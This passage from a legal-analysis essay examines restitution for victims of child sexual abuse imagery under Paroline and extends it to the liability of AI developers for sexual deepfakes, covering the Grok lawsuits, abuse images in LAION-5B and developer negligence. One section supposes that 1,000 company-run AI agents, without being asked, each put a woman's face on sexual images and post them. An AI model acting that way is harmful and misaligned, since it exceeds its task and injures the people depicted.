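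The $3,000 minimum is more than 60 times what each person would owe if Amy's losses were divided equally among the 71,000 people her lawyers estimated, so it makes more sense as a way to get her paid by the offenders who are caught than as a measure of each offender's share. At $3,000 each, about 1,133 defendants, under 2 percent of the 71,000, would have to pay to cover her $3.4 million in losses. The roughly 180 orders she had in 2014 would have brought in $540,000 at that rate. A victim with $100,000 in losses would need payments from 34 defendants.

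A victim can also take a single payment from a government reserve. The Act set the payment at $35,000 for the first year and tied it to inflation. She does not have to prove any losses, because the judge only has to find that she is a victim of someone convicted of trafficking. Her lawyer may take no more than 15 percent of the payment. If she later seeks restitution, the judge subtracts the payment from her losses. A victim who has already collected more than the fixed sum in restitution cannot take the payment, which made Amy ineligible from the start.

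Offenders fund the reserve through assessments, which they owe on top of any restitution. In 2018 the maximum assessment was $17,000 for possession, $35,000 for other trafficking offences and $50,000 for production, and these limits also rise with inflation. Bhatty had proposed a similar fund, though hers would have replaced individual restitution and paid victims whether or not they took part in a case. Her fund would have drawn on the same offenders, and 80 percent of those whose finances she examined were spending more than they earned or owed more than they owned. People outside the Justice Department cannot easily tell whether the assessments cover the payments. The Act required the department to report to Congress on the reserve's funding by December 2020, but according to Jipping and Marsh it had not done so as of August 2025.

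### Seven victims of one defendant

Moises Sotelo moderated a group on a social media app where people shared links to child sexual abuse material. He pleaded guilty to receiving such material, and a trial judge in Florida ordered him to pay seven victims a total of $30,000. In *United States v. Moises Abraham Sotelo*, Lagoa (2025) upheld the order for the Eleventh Circuit and explained how the trial judge had reached each figure.

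The judge first had to know whose images Sotelo had. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that keeps a database of known images, checked his files against it using hash values, which work like digital fingerprints. It recognised 130 series of images. Victims in seven of those series submitted claims. Prosecutors later withdrew one claim because the woman was not in the files. For the remaining seven claims, the judge considered the losses, the sums already collected, the number of files and the fact that Sotelo had not produced any of them.

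| Victim (pseudonym) | Total losses | Already collected | Images and videos of her | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maureen | $205,128 | $187,528 | 5 | $3,000 |
| Pia | $1.07–1.71 million | $423,827 | 16 | $5,000 |
| Violet | $768,000–813,000 | $226,228 | 30 | $10,000 |
| Maria | $125,000 | $0 | 5 | $3,000 |
| Tori | $20,500 | $18,078 | 2 | $3,000 |
| Fiona | at least $2.56 million | $24,000 | 3 | $3,000 |
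| Jenny | $1.75–3.00 million | $113,862 | 6 | $3,000 |

The awards follow the number of files much more closely than they follow the losses. The judge said that Sotelo's causal role was greater for Violet because he had more images and videos of her, but did not explain why 30 files justified an award of $10,000. Fiona's $3,000 award is about 0.1 percent of her losses, while Tori's award is nearly 15 percent of hers. It is hard to believe that Sotelo's relative role in Tori's losses was more than 100 times his role in Fiona's. Five of the seven women and girls received the minimum.

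Tori's award also exceeds the $2,422 she had left to recover by the judge's own figures. The judge thought her losses were "almost certainly understated" because her lawyer was still collecting documents. If they were not understated, the rule that liability ends at full payment should stop her from receiving the extra $578. Maureen had already collected more than the lower estimate of her losses, so Sotelo argued that he owed her nothing. Lagoa found no authority requiring the judge to choose the lower estimate.

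Sotelo also argued that nobody could measure his relative role without finding out how many people had seen each victim's images. Lagoa rejected this argument, writing that the Act did not require such a finding and that the evidence would not always exist. Congress had adopted the approach in *Paroline*, including its rough factors. A judge in the Eleventh Circuit can therefore set a defendant's relative share without knowing, even approximately, how many people had seen the images.

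Four of the victims had not yet learned that their images were online. Lagoa held that they could still receive restitution, because the Act covers losses that a judge can reasonably project, and because lawyers' fees and medical costs count as well as therapy. This is reasonable if the victims are likely to find out, but part of each award then depends on a prediction that they will.

The notices that tell victims about new cases can do harm too. Maureen at first did not want them, then signed up so she could pay for therapy. She told an examiner that when the number reached 200, "I broke down." A victim must still make a claim in a defendant's case to collect the minimum from him, which is a good reason for some victims to prefer the one-off payment.

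### Assessments of the Act

Jipping and Marsh call the Act a major improvement. By their figures, the share of child pornography offenders not ordered to pay restitution fell from around 90 percent to an average of 35 percent in the six years after it passed, and the median award rose by 165 percent after inflation. Both men have an interest in the Act's success, since Marsh represented Amy and Jipping was Hatch's chief counsel when Hatch introduced it. Their figures do not separate the Act's effect from other changes, such as more victims having lawyers, and some offenders sentenced in those years had committed their crimes before it passed. Even with these limits and the doubts about their earlier numbers, the fall is too large to dismiss.

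Much of the restitution that courts order also goes unpaid. The Government Accountability Office found $110 billion in unpaid federal restitution of all kinds, of which officials considered $100 billion uncollectible because the offenders could not pay. Jipping and Marsh want victims to be able to use the government's own collection tools, including liens on property and deductions from wages. They would also extend the minimum award to production offences and raise it with inflation, which would have brought it to almost $3,900 by 2025. Their most ambitious proposal would make every defendant fully liable, which they call aggregate causation. That would help a victim whose offender has money, like the one who paid Amy over $1 million, but it would do little against the majority of offenders, who have almost nothing to collect.

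Lollar (2013), in *Child Pornography and the Restitution Revolution*, objected to these restitution awards before *Paroline* reached the Supreme Court. She argued that courts were paying victims simply because someone had viewed their images, as if they were owed a royalty, and were in effect awarding damages for pain and suffering in a criminal case. She also thought the courts relied on theories of harm that neither social science nor law supported. That second criticism is hard to maintain in cases like Maureen's, where the claims include individual psychological reports and estimates of financial loss. The royalty comparison fits better since Congress set a fixed minimum per victim in 2018, which looks rather like a fee. In 2025 the Eleventh Circuit described a case in which the defendant, Kluge, owed exactly $3,000 to each of 13 victims. Unlike a royalty, though, the payments stop when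 the victim has recovered her losses.

Defence lawyers have also argued that a compulsory minimum works as a fine, so a jury should decide the facts behind it. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the demand for a jury in Kluge's case and again in Wien's. One of the precedents it followed was based on the court never having classed restitution as a criminal penalty. That reason is much weaker after *Ellingburg*, which the opinion in Wien's case does not discuss. The court's other reason, that the law sets no maximum for restitution, is still valid.

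## How AI contributors compare with possessors of images

Courts have learned to set a possessor's share without measuring his causal role at all precisely. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to extend this approach to AI developers, so anyone who wants to make the case must assemble it from the Supreme Court's own reasoning. The argument needs five premises:

1. The victim has one loss, which comes from a body of content as a whole.
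2. Each contributor is part of the cause of that loss, although no single contributor was necessary for it.
3. Each contributor did something wrong.
4. A court can rank the contributors' roles.
5. If each contributor pays according to its role, the payments add up to real compensation.

In Amy's case, the majority in effect accepted the first four premises and hoped that the fifth would prove true. Applying the argument to AI developers raises separate difficulties with fault, measurement and collection. These difficulties matter only if the causal part of the argument works, which requires a single loss and a group of contributors none of whom was necessary for it. Whether those conditions are met depends on how the images were made.

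### One image from one chain

In the simplest case, one user makes one image with one model, as the man did with his colleague's photograph. In March 2026, three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI over images of this kind. They allege that someone close to one of them turned ordinary photographs, including a yearbook portrait, into sexual images. Their lawyers argue in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026) that such an image "could not have existed but for the model", because the user only types a request and the model carries out every later step.

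The lawyers are claiming but-for causation, which nobody could prove against Paroline but which the U.S. Supreme Court thought easy to prove against many producers of abuse images. If the lawyers are right, a developer's causal position is closer to that of Amy's uncle than to Paroline's, since without the model there would be no picture to trade. The relative-role rule would not apply, because it is a fallback for losses that nobody can trace to a particular defendant. The victim would seek her full losses from the developer, and the developer would argue that the *Paroline* rule should apply.

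People who later collect the images are in Paroline's position. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that the perpetrator traded their images in Telegram groups with hundreds of other users. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children now has the images in its database, so the girls can expect notices for years, as Amy could. A court could apply the relative-role rule to each collector while treating the developer as a but-for cause of the whole episode.

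A developer might reply that the user would have gone to another model. Robertson's version of the but-for test corrects only the defendant's wrongful conduct, so a court would imagine a model that refused the request and ask what the user would have done next. The answer will vary from case to case. Jane Doe 4, a Wyoming woman who joined the Tennessee suit in July 2026, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about 11. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), her lawyer said police had told her that the stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. If so, a refusal by Grok would probably have prevented many of those images.

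Even if the user would certainly have found another model, that is a weak excuse for the developer whose model made the image. It resembles the argument of a man who shoots a traveller and then points out that the traveller's water was already poisoned. Courts are unlikely to let one careless company escape liability because another was ready to do the same thing.

The victim also has to know which model made the picture. The Tennessee plaintiffs first alleged that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Grok. In July they added Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion models, and alleged that the app relied on its tools. Both allegations could be true, since an app can use more than one model, but the plaintiffs may not yet know whether they are. xAI's records might help, because the plaintiffs believe that every Grok request runs on xAI's servers, including those made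 through other companies' apps. Stability AI releases its weights, so others can run its models without the company seeing their requests.

The relative-role rule would not solve this problem. Everyone agreed that Paroline had two of Amy's images, and the dispute was about what restitution he owed, if any. If a court does not know whether xAI's model or Stability AI's made a picture, it cannot rank the companies' roles, and one of them may have had no role at all.

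Once the model is known, the hardest question is proximate cause, because the user chose to commit a crime and the developer did not ask him to. Legal systems are only beginning to answer it:

- Under German criminal law, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), the user is the main offender. Whoever is responsible for the AI system may be an accomplice for giving him access to it.
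- In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model already had the ability to produce sexual content. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts, the dispute turned on why the app produced so much of it, and the court found evidence that they had shaped the app to do so.
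- In the United States, xAI is suing one of its own users, a man in South Carolina whom it accuses of making abuse images of children with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI is also defending lawsuits that argue the opposite, that the company is responsible for what Grok makes.

The American lawsuits are at an early stage. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge has refused to pause a separate case that women brought over Grok deepfakes or to transfer it to Texas. The ruling did not settle who is responsible.

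These disputes reverse the difficulty in *Paroline*, where foreseeability was easy to establish and factual causation was hard. It is fairly easy to say that a model helped to cause the harm from a single image it generated. A court will struggle more to decide whether the developer should be liable for what a stranger did with the model, and *Paroline* offers little guidance on that.

### Ten thousand images of one woman

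A closer match to Amy's case is a person whom thousands of strangers have targeted using several models. Suppose 4,000 users have made 10,000 sexual images of the same woman and shared them online. They made 6,000 with developer A's models, 3,000 with developer B's and 1,000 with developer C's. The police have told her these totals, but she has seen only a few of the images. Her therapy and lost income come to $1,000,000, and nobody can trace any of that to a particular image.

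The example is invented, and no known lawsuit has quite these facts. Jane Doe 4 was depicted in 7,000 images, but one man made them all with one chatbot. The volume of images in the example is still realistic. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, cites an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days from late December 2025, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

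The users in the example resemble possessors. Each made two or three pictures on average, or 0.025 percent of the total. If any one of them had made none, more than 9,990 images would probably remain, and no psychologist could show that the woman would need less therapy. The users did more than Paroline in one respect, because each added new pictures and he had only copies of old ones. But each can still argue, as Paroline did, that his conduct made no provable difference to the victim's losses.

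Developer A cannot make that argument so easily. Without A's models there would still be 4,000 images, and whether the reduction would have helped the woman depends on how her distress grows with the number of images. Keren-Paz and Wright think a victim's distress rises steeply with the first viewers and then levels off. If the same is true of images, there is some number beyond which her losses stay at the full $1,000,000. The table shows what would happen to her losses without each developer's images, for four guesses at that number.

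| Images enough to cause the full loss | Without A (4,000 left) | Without B (7,000 left) | Without C (9,000 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | Full loss | Full loss | Full loss |
| 5,000 | Smaller loss | Full loss | Full loss |
| 8,000 | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Full loss |
| 9,500 | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Smaller loss |

If 3,500 images were enough to cause the whole loss, no developer was necessary and the case has the same structure as *Paroline*. If it took 5,000 or more, A was a but-for cause of at least part of the loss. It is therefore much less safe to assume that no individual defendant was necessary when there are three large developers than when there are thousands of small possessors. In practice the woman would have trouble using this against A, because no expert can say how many images it took for her distress to level off. A court might be confident that A had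 made things worse but unable to say how much, and the majority's rule covers that situation.

The result of the NESS test also depends on whether a court counts companies or images. Suppose 5,000 images were enough to cause the harm. A's 6,000 are sufficient by themselves, while B and C together have only 4,000. If the court treats each company's output as a single block, B and C are not necessary to any sufficient set, so neither is a cause. It would be very odd to excuse B, whose models made 3,000 sexual pictures of the woman, because A's made even more. If the court counts images instead, B's 3,000 and any 2,000 of A's make a sufficient set that would be insufficient without B's, so B is a cause. The same reasoning applies to C's 1,000 images.

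The table is based on the assumption that A's users would have given up without A's models. Some would have moved to B or C, or to an older model on their own computers. Stability AI's experience suggests that many people do switch. It filtered sexual content out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion, and researchers whose work Michigan Public describes found that version much less popular than those before and after it. If most of A's users would have switched, A's images are still part of the harm that occurred, but better safeguards at A would have prevented less harm than its 6,000 images suggest. Safeguards at all three developers would have prevented far more, and aggregate causation is meant for such cases.

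On any of these views, A had a large role. A's models made 60 percent of the images, about 2,400 times as many as the average user. Paroline had two pictures of Amy. By the time the Supreme Court heard his case, police had sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children more than 70,000 files showing her, according to Binford, Giesbrecht-McKee and colleagues. Two files are about 0.003 percent of that total, and the true fraction is smaller because police never found most of the copies.

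The difference in scale undermines several of the majority's reasons for keeping Paroline's payment small. His contribution was tiny compared with everyone else's, while A's models made more images than B's and C's combined. Section 36 of the Restatement, the exception for trivial contributors, would not help A or B, and C, whose models made a tenth of the images, would have difficulty qualifying. If A had to pay for the whole loss, it would be covering the shares of two other developers, whereas Paroline would have been covering those of tens of thousands of strangers. However, A would also be paying for its own users' crimes.

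Paroline's lack of contact with the other offenders was another reason for the result. A developer that hosts its own model deals with every user and may have charged them a subscription fee. A developer that releases its weights may never learn that a particular user exists, so it is closer to Paroline on this point, although its model can still produce thousands of images.

Each possessor added his own viewing to the others', so the possessors' roles could in principle sum to the whole. In the example, users and developers instead contribute in sequence, and every image needed both. The 4,000 users together account for all 10,000 images, and so do the three developers, so the percentages for the two groups add up to 200. Counting images can show that A did twice as much as B, but not how to divide the harm from one image between the person who asked for it and the company whose model made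 it.

The Tennessee case may not test any of this, because the plaintiffs have proposed separate nationwide classes against xAI and Stability AI, according to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. Each class would consist of people whose childhood photographs were put through that company's technology. Someone whose photographs were put through both companies' technology could belong to both classes, and a court would then have to decide whether she had suffered one loss or two.

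### What is known about the harm

The comparison with Amy holds only if the woman's $1,000,000 is a single loss. There is little research on this. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) review the evidence on children and conclude that it is not yet clear whether synthetic images cause a distinct pattern of trauma in victims who know about them. They think the known harms of ordinary abuse images, including post-traumatic stress, shame, anxiety and self-blame, are almost certain to persist when someone uses AI to multiply or alter existing pictures.

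They also cite a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation where Portnoff works, in which 84 percent of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. This establishes what young people believe about the harm, not how much victims suffer. Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* (2025) reports that one in eight teenagers personally knows someone targeted by a deepfake, which suggests how common the problem is. But a court deciding on an award needs to know what treatment victims require and how much income they lose, and neither survey measures that.

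The most detailed accounts come from lawsuits and are still allegations. In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp*, one girl has nightmares, trouble eating and sleeping, and special arrangements at school. Another sought medical help because she could not sleep, and fears that college admissions officers will find the images and think they are real. All three are anxious about who has seen the images and whether people will recognise them.

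These fears closely resemble Amy's, and they support treating the distress as a single loss. The girls fear an unknown audience and pictures that nobody can take back, so it would make little sense to ask which image caused which part of the distress. The number of images also seems to matter less than one might expect. The girl with nightmares had found at least five files, while another girl knew of only one image of herself and describes much the same fear. This is weak evidence, since the same lawyers wrote both accounts, but it fits the view that distress rises quickly with the first images and then levels off.

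Synthetic images can cause a harm that was absent from Amy's case, because people may believe a fake is real. Amy's images recorded actual abuse, whereas a girl in a synthetic image may have to persuade her school or an employer that what it shows never happened. The damage to her reputation may depend on how convincing the image is, so one realistic image from developer C might do more harm than hundreds of crude ones from developer A.

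Other losses have causes that a court can separate. Jane Doe 4's stepfather killed himself two days after police searched his devices and charged him, and she had to help her mother through his death while coping with what he had done. Some of her distress comes from betrayal and bereavement, which she would have suffered even if no stranger had seen an image. She also alleges that xAI ignored repeated police requests for the internet address that could have identified him. If he used the extra time to make or trade more pictures, xAI alone would be responsible for the delay. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the company's one tip to the authorities included only the original photograph.

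The woman in the example could have separable losses too. If an employer withdrew a job offer after seeing one picture from B's model, she could trace the lost wages to B and to the user who made the picture. If she paid a service a fee for each image it removed, the bill would divide in proportion to the number of pictures. A court following the majority's approach should subtract such losses first and apply the relative-role rule only to the rest. The example assumes that none of the $1,000,000 can be traced this way, but real cases will probably include some losses that can.

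A picture that a user generated privately, and that the woman depicted never learned of, causes her no loss, just as the secret possessor's copy did not add to Amy's distress. A developer's server logs may therefore overstate the developer's role, because they include pictures that nobody shared. The logs can also add to her losses, since she may well feel worse if she learns from them that there were 10,000 pictures instead of 500.

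### A survivor's images in the training data

Some survivors of real abuse are connected to AI models through the training data, before any user types a request. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned image links that Stability AI and others had used for training. Stanford researchers compared the hash values of files with those of known abuse images. They found more than 1,000 abuse images after checking only a subset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The researchers' announcement, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, gave the number of known images as "hundreds".

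Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. LAION later released a corrected collection, but this did not change the copies of older models already on people's computers. Mithani (2025) writes that many generated abuse images come from open-source models with real abuse in their training data. The plaintiffs in the Tennessee case allege that Stability AI released its first Stable Diffusion model knowing that the model had been trained on such material. The company told NPR that it takes its ethical responsibilities seriously and has "implemented robust safeguards".

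In August 2026 a survivor whose abuse images have circulated for nearly two decades sued xAI. According to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), she alleges that Grok drew on those images to produce new ones of her, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified the results. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* adds that police have submitted hundreds of thousands of files from her case to the American centre. Her lawyers point out that Grok's terms treat posts on X as training material, so abuse images on X probably ended up in the model. The terms show that xAI could have used such posts, but not that it used hers or failed to filter them out. There is no public sign that xAI trained on LAION-5B.

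Her claim could rest on either of two injuries, which raise different causal questions. One is the distress of learning that companies copied her abuse images into their training sets, which is very close to Amy's injury. A developer that downloaded the images had copies of them, as Paroline did, and each additional company added to the total she might learn about. If hundreds of developers had used the same collection, no single developer would be necessary for her distress, and a relative-role rule would suit them fairly well. Paroline admitted knowing possession, while a developer may not have known what it had, but this difference affects fault more than causation.

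The other injury comes from what the model produces, and its link to her pictures is much harder to prove. A thousand abuse images among five billion is one in five million. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that a model can combine what it has learned from harmless pictures of children with what it has learned from adult pornography, so it might produce abusive images without any real abuse in its training data. They cite research showing that careful filtering makes a model harder to adapt to harmful uses. This suggests that the material matters in bulk, though any one picture is unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

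When one developer trains a model on many survivors' images, each survivor can say that her images contributed slightly to the model. This resembles aggregate causation, but the resemblance is a misleading guide to who should pay, because the images are many and the wrongdoer is one. Under *Paroline*, courts divide one victim's loss among many offenders. The decision provides no method for dividing one developer's payment among many victims.

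If the survivor is recognisable in a new image, she has a better claim, but the training data may have little to do with the image. A user could have uploaded one of her old pictures and asked Grok to alter it, or fine-tuned a model on a few dozen of them. Her lawyers allege that hash values from her known images have appeared in deepfakes made with Grok. Hashing identifies copies and close variants, so a match would suggest an edited copy of an old file more than a new picture assembled from training data. In that case, the model made a new image of an identifiable person at one user's request, and the causal questions are the same as for the Tennessee teenagers.

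Her losses are also difficult to separate, because she was already suffering from the traffic in her real images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that new synthetic abuse could distort a survivor's memories of what happened to her. A psychologist would have to say how much of her therapy is due to the original abuser, how much to two decades of possessors and how much to Grok. Appeals courts already disagree about whether judges must separate losses caused by the original abuse from those caused by the later traffic, and synthetic images would add a third cause. It might be more realistic to treat real and synthetic images of her as a single body of content, with the developer as one more contributor to a loss that possessors are already paying for.

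### A thousand agents and one company

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that agents could automate attempts to contact or groom children. One company can run many agents at once. Suppose a company uses 1,000 agents to promote a dating site and, without being asked, each agent puts the same woman's face on ten sexual pictures and posts them. This again produces 10,000 images, and the woman would still have been distressed if any one of the agents had not taken part.

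The agents' roles look like those of possessors, but an agent cannot own money or owe a debt. The company started all 1,000 of them, and without it there would be no pictures, so it is an ordinary but-for cause of the whole loss. The majority's main objection to full liability was that Paroline would be liable for the acts of thousands of strangers, whereas this company would be liable only for its own operation. The majority also thought contact between offenders mattered, but it makes little difference here whether the agents exchanged messages or worked separately, because the same company started them all.

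Treating each agent as a separate contributor could even let a company escape liability by splitting a job among enough agents, because a court that looked at them one at a time might excuse every one as trivial under section 36. The relevant count for the *Paroline* rule is how many people or companies could owe money.

That number changes if 1,000 different businesses each run one agent on the same developer's model. Each business contributed to only ten of the 10,000 pictures and can argue, as Paroline did, that the woman would have suffered just as much without it. The developer contributed to all of them. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so a single flaw in its training may explain every picture, and correcting it might have prevented them all. The relative-role rule could then fit the businesses while the developer faced a claim for the full loss. If the businesses used models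 from several developers, the positions would be much like those of A, B and C, except that the businesses, unlike the 4,000 users, never wanted a sexual image of anyone.

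## When a developer has done wrong

Paroline's guilty plea established that he had done wrong before any court considered what he owed. Most AI developers have not been convicted of a crime, and one whose model made 6,000 sexual images of a woman may argue that only the people who requested them broke the law. A court would have to reject that argument before it could order the developer to pay a share of her losses.

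The possible grounds for rejecting it range from serious crime to ordinary carelessness, and differ mainly in how much the developer must have known or intended. Some legislatures have begun to write rules specifically for AI.

### Could a developer be guilty of the user's crime?

A criminal conviction would put a developer closest to Paroline's position. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, a study by researchers at the University of Passau, examines that possibility under German law. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately analysed the same hypothetical scenarios, then settled their disagreements. In the basic scenario, someone takes state-of-the-art precautions while training a general-purpose image model and publishes it for download. A user in Germany then deliberately uses it to make realistic images of child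 sexual abuse. The researchers then changed one fact at a time, such as the model's purpose or whether the developer hosts it.

The user is the main offender in every version, so the key question is whether the developer aided and abetted the crime. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, so the accused would be a person, such as a company's legal representative or an independent researcher. Aiding and abetting requires intent, so carelessness is not enough. But German law defines intent broadly enough to include "conditional" intent, which covers someone who recognises that a crime may follow and accepts the risk.

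Most of the facts that mattered were therefore evidence of what the developer had accepted:

- If state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a tolerable level, a court is unlikely to find aiding and abetting. Weak or missing safeguards suggest that the developer knowingly accepted the risk.
- It makes no difference whether a model is meant for pictures of furniture or of people. A stated purpose that includes nudity helps to prove intent, and one that includes child sexual abuse makes it clear.
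- If a third party has modified the model, responsibility shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. The original developer is further removed from the user but can still be guilty.
- Terms of use that prohibit abuse images do not protect the developer. A prosecutor could even cite them as proof that the developer foresaw the crime and accepted it.

A developer that bans a misuse in its terms of use has foreseen that misuse, but the ban does not by itself show that the developer accepted it, just as a shop's sign against shoplifting does not show that the shop accepts shoplifting. The ban should count against the developer only if the developer made no serious attempt to enforce it.

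The researchers knew of no pending prosecution of an AI provider, although the Shanghai court that convicted AlienChat's developers had reached a similar result under Chinese law. In a similar case in 1998, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used its internet service to reach abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

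American prosecutors can charge companies as well as people, and anyone who aids a federal crime is guilty of the crime itself. A company convicted of aiding an offence in chapter 110 would owe restitution under section 2259, and if the offence counted as trafficking, the *Paroline* rule would apply directly. But the law generally requires the helper to intend that the crime succeed, so accepting the risk that it will happen is not enough.

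The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of civil aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social media companies that knew the Islamic State group was using their services. All nine justices thought the companies had merely failed to stop people who were using a service open to everyone. A chatbot that draws the illegal picture does more than fail to stop its user, but a prosecutor would probably still need evidence that the developer wanted such pictures made, for example that it advertised its model for that purpose.

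### Carelessness and defective design

A developer can be negligent without intending harm. The victim must show that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a kind of harm that negligence law covers. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose that each year a filter would cost $2 million and spare 60 women losses of $50,000 each. It would prevent $3 million of harm, so leaving it out is careless. If the filter also blocked many harmless requests, that would add to its cost.

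The kind of harm may be a serious obstacle, because negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury, and courts have traditionally limited claims for emotional or purely financial harm. A woman who needs therapy and loses her job because of a fake picture has suffered both of these harms but no physical injury.

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, wants courts to close this gap. Developers would owe a duty of care covering emotional and economic injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. In such cases, or when a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could also reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. These proposals fit Grok fairly well. An illustrator who drew a stranger naked at a customer's request and pinned the picture to a public noticeboard would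 be doing wrong, even though the idea was the customer's. But a victim who sues today has to rely on existing law.

She can also claim that the model is a defective product. In many states she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, but she need not have bought or used the product herself. It is less certain whether software counts as a product.

A federal judge in Florida considered that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major ruling of its kind. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed.

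Garcia had also sued Google, which did not run the app. She alleged that Google had supplied technology and other support to the app's maker, whose founders had worked on the underlying model at Google. The maker of a component is usually liable only if the component is defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product. The judge found Garcia's allegations against Google sufficient and allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and no jury decided whether Google was at fault because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

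The component rule could matter a great deal for abusive images. A developer that helps integrate its model into a "nudifier" app would be in much the same position as Google. If the app's operator instead downloaded the weights without any contact with the developer, the victim would have to show that the base model itself was defective.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make product claims easier. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Emotional distress and damage to reputation would count as harm. A deployer that substantially changed a system, or deliberately misused it, could be liable in the same way as a developer. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if still pending when the current Congress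 ends in early January 2027.

### The user's deliberate crime

A careless developer can still argue that the user is to blame for choosing to commit a crime. Courts once readily accepted that a deliberate crime broke the causal link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm. Under the stricter rule in the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, a crime does not excuse careless conduct if the risk of that particular crime is part of what made the conduct careless.

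In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had reduced security at an apartment building while crime there was rising, and an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The court held the landlord liable because the missing security should have prevented this kind of attack. But in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The makers could foresee shootings in general, but several sales and at least one crime lay between them and each victim, and they had little control over the people who fired the guns.

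A company that hosts an image model resembles the landlord in that every request passes through a system it controls. But it has no relationship with the woman in the picture, whereas the landlord had a lease with the tenant. A developer that publishes its weights is closer to the gun makers. It can foresee abuse in general but has no later chance to stop a particular user.

Every developer of image models now knows that some users will try to make abusive pictures, so few can excuse themselves by arguing that a user's crime was unforeseeable. But foreseeing a crime does not prove that a developer was careless, because the developer may do everything reasonable to prevent it and still fail.

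### The Grok lawsuits

The Grok incident has produced the largest group of cases on these questions. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that from December 2024, paying users of X could tag Grok under a photograph and ask for a change, and the chatbot would post the result publicly in reply. xAI opened image generation to everyone on X a year later and restricted it again on January 8, 2026.

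A South Carolina woman filed a class action against xAI, the maker of Grok, on January 23. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that she had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and that by the next day Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) says her complaint alleges that xAI knew the technology endangered women and girls but chose to profit from the demand for such images. Ashley St. Clair, who had sued separately, argues that Grok is a defective product for which xAI is strictly liable, so she need not prove carelessness. The class action makes similar claims.

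Three more people have joined the class action. Two are X users who found altered pictures of themselves that Grok had posted. In their cases, as in the first plaintiff's, a user requested the image but xAI's own system published it. The third, South Carolina Roe, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise photographs of her as a child. Those pictures never appeared on X, and her father faces charges over child sexual abuse material. xAI can blame an intervening criminal much more plausibly in her case than in the others.

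The rulings so far are procedural, including the refusal to pause the case or move it to Texas. Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* that a judge also let the plaintiffs keep using pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable.

The states have taken another approach. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies, including xAI under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, sets out Virginia's main allegations:

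- xAI left out safeguards that most major developers use, and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.
- Its published instructions to Grok included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a child.
- When it restricted image generation to paying users in January, abuse continued and became profitable.
- It told the public that it had stopped Grok from undressing real people, but users could still do this through a separate app and website.

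xAI replied that "bad actors" had misused the tool, that it had promptly tightened its protections and that offenders should face prosecution. If Virginia proves its allegations, this will be a weak excuse, since a company that advertises nudity and tells its model to assume good intent can hardly be surprised by what users request. The comparison with other developers would also help a private plaintiff show that a safer design was available.

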